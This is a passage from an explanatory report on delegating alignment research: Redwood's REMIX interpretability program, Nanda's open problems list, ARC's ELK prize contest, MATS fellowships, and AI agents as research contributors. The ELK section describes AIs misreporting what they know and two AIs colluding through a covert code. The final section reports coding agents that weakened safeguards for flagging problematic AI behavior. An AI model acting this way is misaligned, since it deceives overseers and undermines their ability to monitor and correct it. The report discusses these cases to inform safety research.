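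### Redwood's interpretability program

In the winter of 2022–2023, Redwood tried to bring 30 to 50 people into its research, planning to pay them to spend at least a month in Berkeley. *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)* (Nadeau et al., 2022) invited applications from people who could program and knew linear algebra, with or without research experience in the field.

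The subject was mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the calculations inside a model produce its behavior. For example, after "Sam and Priya were cooking, and Priya handed the spoon to", a language model usually predicts "Sam". Redwood had worked out which parts of GPT-2 small, an early language model, make this kind of prediction and what each part does. Participants would try to explain other behaviors in the same way.

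According to Redwood Research, the main obstacle to running many such projects at once had been the lack of a clear standard of evidence. It now had a common test, causal scrubbing. Roughly speaking, a researcher states which parts of the model matter and what information each one carries. Software then replaces a part's activity with its activity on a different sentence, chosen so that the part should carry the same information if the explanation is right. If the model's predictions get much worse, the explanation is wrong or incomplete, though an explanation that passes the test could still be wrong. Redwood planned to require this test for every serious result that participants submitted for internal review.

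Participants were to get much more direction than a list of tasks provides. They would spend the first week learning Redwood's software and reproducing its earlier results, then work in small groups. Redwood hoped some would arrive early and lead teams. The organizers told applicants that Redwood staff would direct the research by default and that nobody needed to bring a plan.

Even with a common test, the work involved a lot of judgment. One Redwood researcher described testing a hunch about what part of a model does and finding it only partly right. A badly chosen test could reject a good idea too early. Redwood's own work on names also produced a surprise that nobody could have included in the instructions. When the researchers disabled the parts that seemed responsible for predicting names, the model still predicted the right name almost as well, because other parts changed their behavior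 to compensate.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the organizers, worried about which behaviors could be studied this way. Redwood had chosen behaviors because they looked easy to explain. Its first attempt to explain how a model chooses between "is" and "was" suggested that the choice depends on a huge number of small effects, and he guessed that this was more typical. If so, a group could produce many sound explanations while learning little about most of what models do. He thought the research would probably still be worth the money, but the decision to proceed also depended on the value of training people and learning how to run a large project.

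Redwood doesn't appear to have published an overall account of what REMIX produced or how much staff time it took. Kidd commented on Redwood's shortage of research managers a few months after the program, but didn't connect the two. REMIX is therefore useful evidence of what Redwood thought parallel research required, but very weak evidence of whether it worked.

### Two hundred open problems

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, offered people tasks without a program to support them. His *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which began to appear in December 2022, gave research questions, background reading and reasons to care about the questions. Volunteers copied the questions into a table, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, with difficulty grades from A (easiest) to D. The table had columns where people could record finished work, say what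 they were working on or ask for a mentor.

Some of the questions were close to specified tasks. One grade A problem is to check whether the mechanism that Redwood found in GPT-2 small also appears in another set of models, and according to the entry, people should be able to reuse Redwood's code almost unchanged. Other problems are much more open-ended. A grade B problem is to see how far one can get in explaining a single neuron, one of the small units that make up a model, so the contributor has to decide when the explanation is good enough. Several entries leave contributors to find an interesting behavior themselves.

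Few people recorded any work on the 200 problems. *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023), a question on a forecasting site, reports that the table gave existing work for only 12 of them by 20 July 2023, about seven months after the list appeared. In the table's first 116 rows, people put their names to 11 problems, and five of those had the same volunteer.

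These figures probably miss a good deal, because contributors had to send in their own updates and someone who solved a problem for a paper had little reason to. The table also doesn't distinguish problems that nobody tried from those that people tried and abandoned. The low count suggests that publishing good questions isn't enough to get most of them answered and the answers collected, but it doesn't show that the tasks were badly written.

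The list seems to have worked better as an introduction to the field. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization that later published its own project ideas, called lists like Nanda's very useful to newcomers. It also wrote that Nanda's list was by then more than a year and a half old, and that some researchers no longer considered many of its ideas to be at the frontier. A lead who hands out a list of tasks therefore has to keep revising it, as the organizers of the Equational Theories Project did.

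### A prize for a conceptual problem

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, had already opened a harder, conceptual problem to outsiders in early 2022, when it offered prizes for ideas about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Suppose an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the AI may know that the diamond is gone even though the footage looks normal. ARC wanted a way to train the AI to answer honestly when someone asks about the diamond.

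If people took the obvious approach and rewarded answers they could confirm, an AI could earn those rewards either by telling the truth or by reporting what a person watching the footage would believe. An AI would give the same answers either way whenever people could see what had happened, but different answers when the thief fooled them.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) couldn't say exactly what a solution would look like, so it defined the task by how earlier methods failed. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed nine features of a situation that would defeat the methods ARC had considered. Entrants had to propose a training method that would still work in such a situation, or argue that the situation was impossible. Any proposal that met this requirement would earn $5,000, even if ARC could then think of a new way to defeat it. A new idea could earn $50,000 if it seemed promising enough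 or if ARC needed a new idea of its own to defeat it.

ARC gave entrants a little direction. It promised to answer questions and, if it had time, to reply to rough outlines with a short verdict. It also warned that the rules weren't fully precise and that it might add new counterexamples during the contest, which later entrants would have to handle too.

*ELK prize results* reports that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000, plus 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. It was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, and several contained ideas or counterexamples it hadn't seen before. But nobody won the $50,000 prize, and ARC described ways to defeat all the main types of proposal.

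Most of the entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered. Sixteen of the winning entries proposed versions of the same idea, rewarding the AI when its answers helped a second AI with another task. ARC objected that the two AIs could develop a code. For example, if the people asking the questions knew nothing about the far side of the moon, the first AI could make up answers about it that secretly carried useful information to the second. Each prize was at least $5,000, so ARC paid at least $80,000 for versions of this idea. New ideas alone would not have justified the expense, but ARC also wanted to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing.

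The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledged that judging the entries involved "fuzzy judgment calls", slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and probable mistakes that it had no time to correct. According to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, eight people won prizes for the first 30 proposals. That leaves about 24 prizes for the other 167, so the success rate fell from roughly one in four to one in seven. The later entries may have been weaker, or the changing rules and standards may have made it harder to win.

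The contest shows that outsiders can work on a conceptual problem once someone has stated it clearly. ARC's staff still had to state the problem, keep the list of counterexamples up to date and decide which proposals passed. The contest is weaker evidence about junior researchers, because the winners included people with considerable experience, such as Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind.

### Fellowships

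Fellowships such as MATS rely less on a written task and give each junior researcher a mentor. Kidd argues that mentors have a lot of knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere, and that their quick feedback helps people avoid predictable mistakes. This knowledge is another example of von Hippel's "sticky" information. A mentor may not know which advice a fellow needs until the fellow gets stuck.

The organizations in the MATS interviews valued fellowships partly because they could observe a candidate for a long time. But they said a three-month project is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. If a mentor can't tell after three months, a good fellowship project is weak evidence that the fellow could have done the work from written instructions.

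Some organizations suggested four-week trials just for hiring, which could screen four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research. Others wanted mentors to write structured evaluations of each fellow's taste, speed, communication and independence, because ordinary academic references praise everyone. Both ideas could help organizations find people who need less supervision, but neither would reduce how much a given junior needs. The interviews didn't compare fellows with similar people who had no mentor, so they can't show how much the mentoring adds.

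### AI agents as contributors

Giving AI agents research tasks is a useful way to test how well people can specify those tasks. If an agent completes a task without help, the instructions, code and documents it had must have been sufficient. Failures are harder to interpret, because the agent may have had clear instructions but lacked the skill to follow them.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is close to the job of a research contributor, and it depends on someone else to define the tasks. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents'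 output.

OpenAI published new estimates in November under the same main title. The table shows how often agents succeeded without human intervention, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 | 1 August to 18 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% | – |
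| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% | – |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | – | 79% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | – | – | 25% |

These figures cover OpenAI's research generally, not just alignment. OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the increase since March may not come only from the agents' improved ability. People delegate more of the tasks they expect to go well.

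The gap between 79% and 25% fits the four tests of a specified task. Someone monitoring a training run usually knows which warning signs to look for, while code that serves models has to work with many other parts of a large system. But the two kinds of task may also differ in length and difficulty. A high success rate is also easier to achieve when problems are rare. If ten of 100 training runs have a problem, an agent that always reports no problem will be right 90 times but miss all ten problems.

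Whether delegation saves time depends on the success rate and on the effort of specifying and checking the tasks. Suppose a lead gives agents ten tasks that would each take a person three hours. With a 46% success rate, the agents save 13.8 hours of work. If the lead spends half an hour per task on instructions and checking, the net saving is 8.8 hours. With a 25% success rate, the net saving is only 2.5 hours, and if instructions and checking take an hour per task at that rate, the lead loses 2.5 hours. This example assumes that failures are worthless but easy to recognize, and a failure that looks like a success could do much more harm.

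Agents often need help with longer tasks. OpenAI's September report found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the previous six months. A lead who wrote the instructions in the morning would often have to step in before collecting the results in the evening.

The most direct 2026 evidence about alignment research is still Chen and colleagues' experiment, in which agents worked toward an automatic score on tests that people had chosen and inspected. Under those conditions, an agent can probably do much of what a lead would otherwise give a junior researcher. The junior researcher would then spend more time building tests, reading the model's answers and looking for ways a good score could be misleading.

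Checking agents' work is especially important when they work on safety. EconoTimes reports that, according to an OpenAI incident report from October, two internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. Someone who checks only whether an agent finished its task could miss a change like that.

*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) distinguishes executing specified tasks from doing open-ended technical work, turning vague concerns into precise questions, and deciding which research matters. In March 2026, Africa predicted that AI would almost fully automate the execution of specified work for most alignment-relevant tasks within six to 12 months, and advised against hiring or funding people mainly to do it. Africa expected the bottleneck to be finding precise questions, which three of the five research agendas on Africa's team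 reportedly still lacked. For example, an AI can suggest 20 ways to define "deceptive alignment", but Africa thinks a person still has to judge which one captures the real concern.

This is an informed argument, not a measurement, and Africa calls the quantitative evidence on finding precise questions "thin". OpenAI's October figures are well short of near-full automation, although they include tasks that Africa would not count as specified execution. The figures for two-to-four-hour tasks also doubled in seven months, so a lead planning next year's program can't assume that today's failures will last.

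The people MATS interviewed also expected less demand for junior technical work within two to five years. They said experienced engineers get more out of AI agents because they notice and correct badly designed code. Junior engineers often accept it, and someone has to rewrite it later. If research works the same way, giving a junior researcher an agent won't remove the need for supervision, because the researcher may not recognize a bad result.

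However, agents may reduce the amount of technical help that supervisors need to give. Several teams at OpenAI that held office hours for researchers with technical problems noticed fewer people coming in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI describes this evidence as anecdotal, and its researchers are not typical beginners. But if agents can answer a junior alignment researcher's questions about broken code, the lead can spend more of their time together discussing what the results mean and what to try next.
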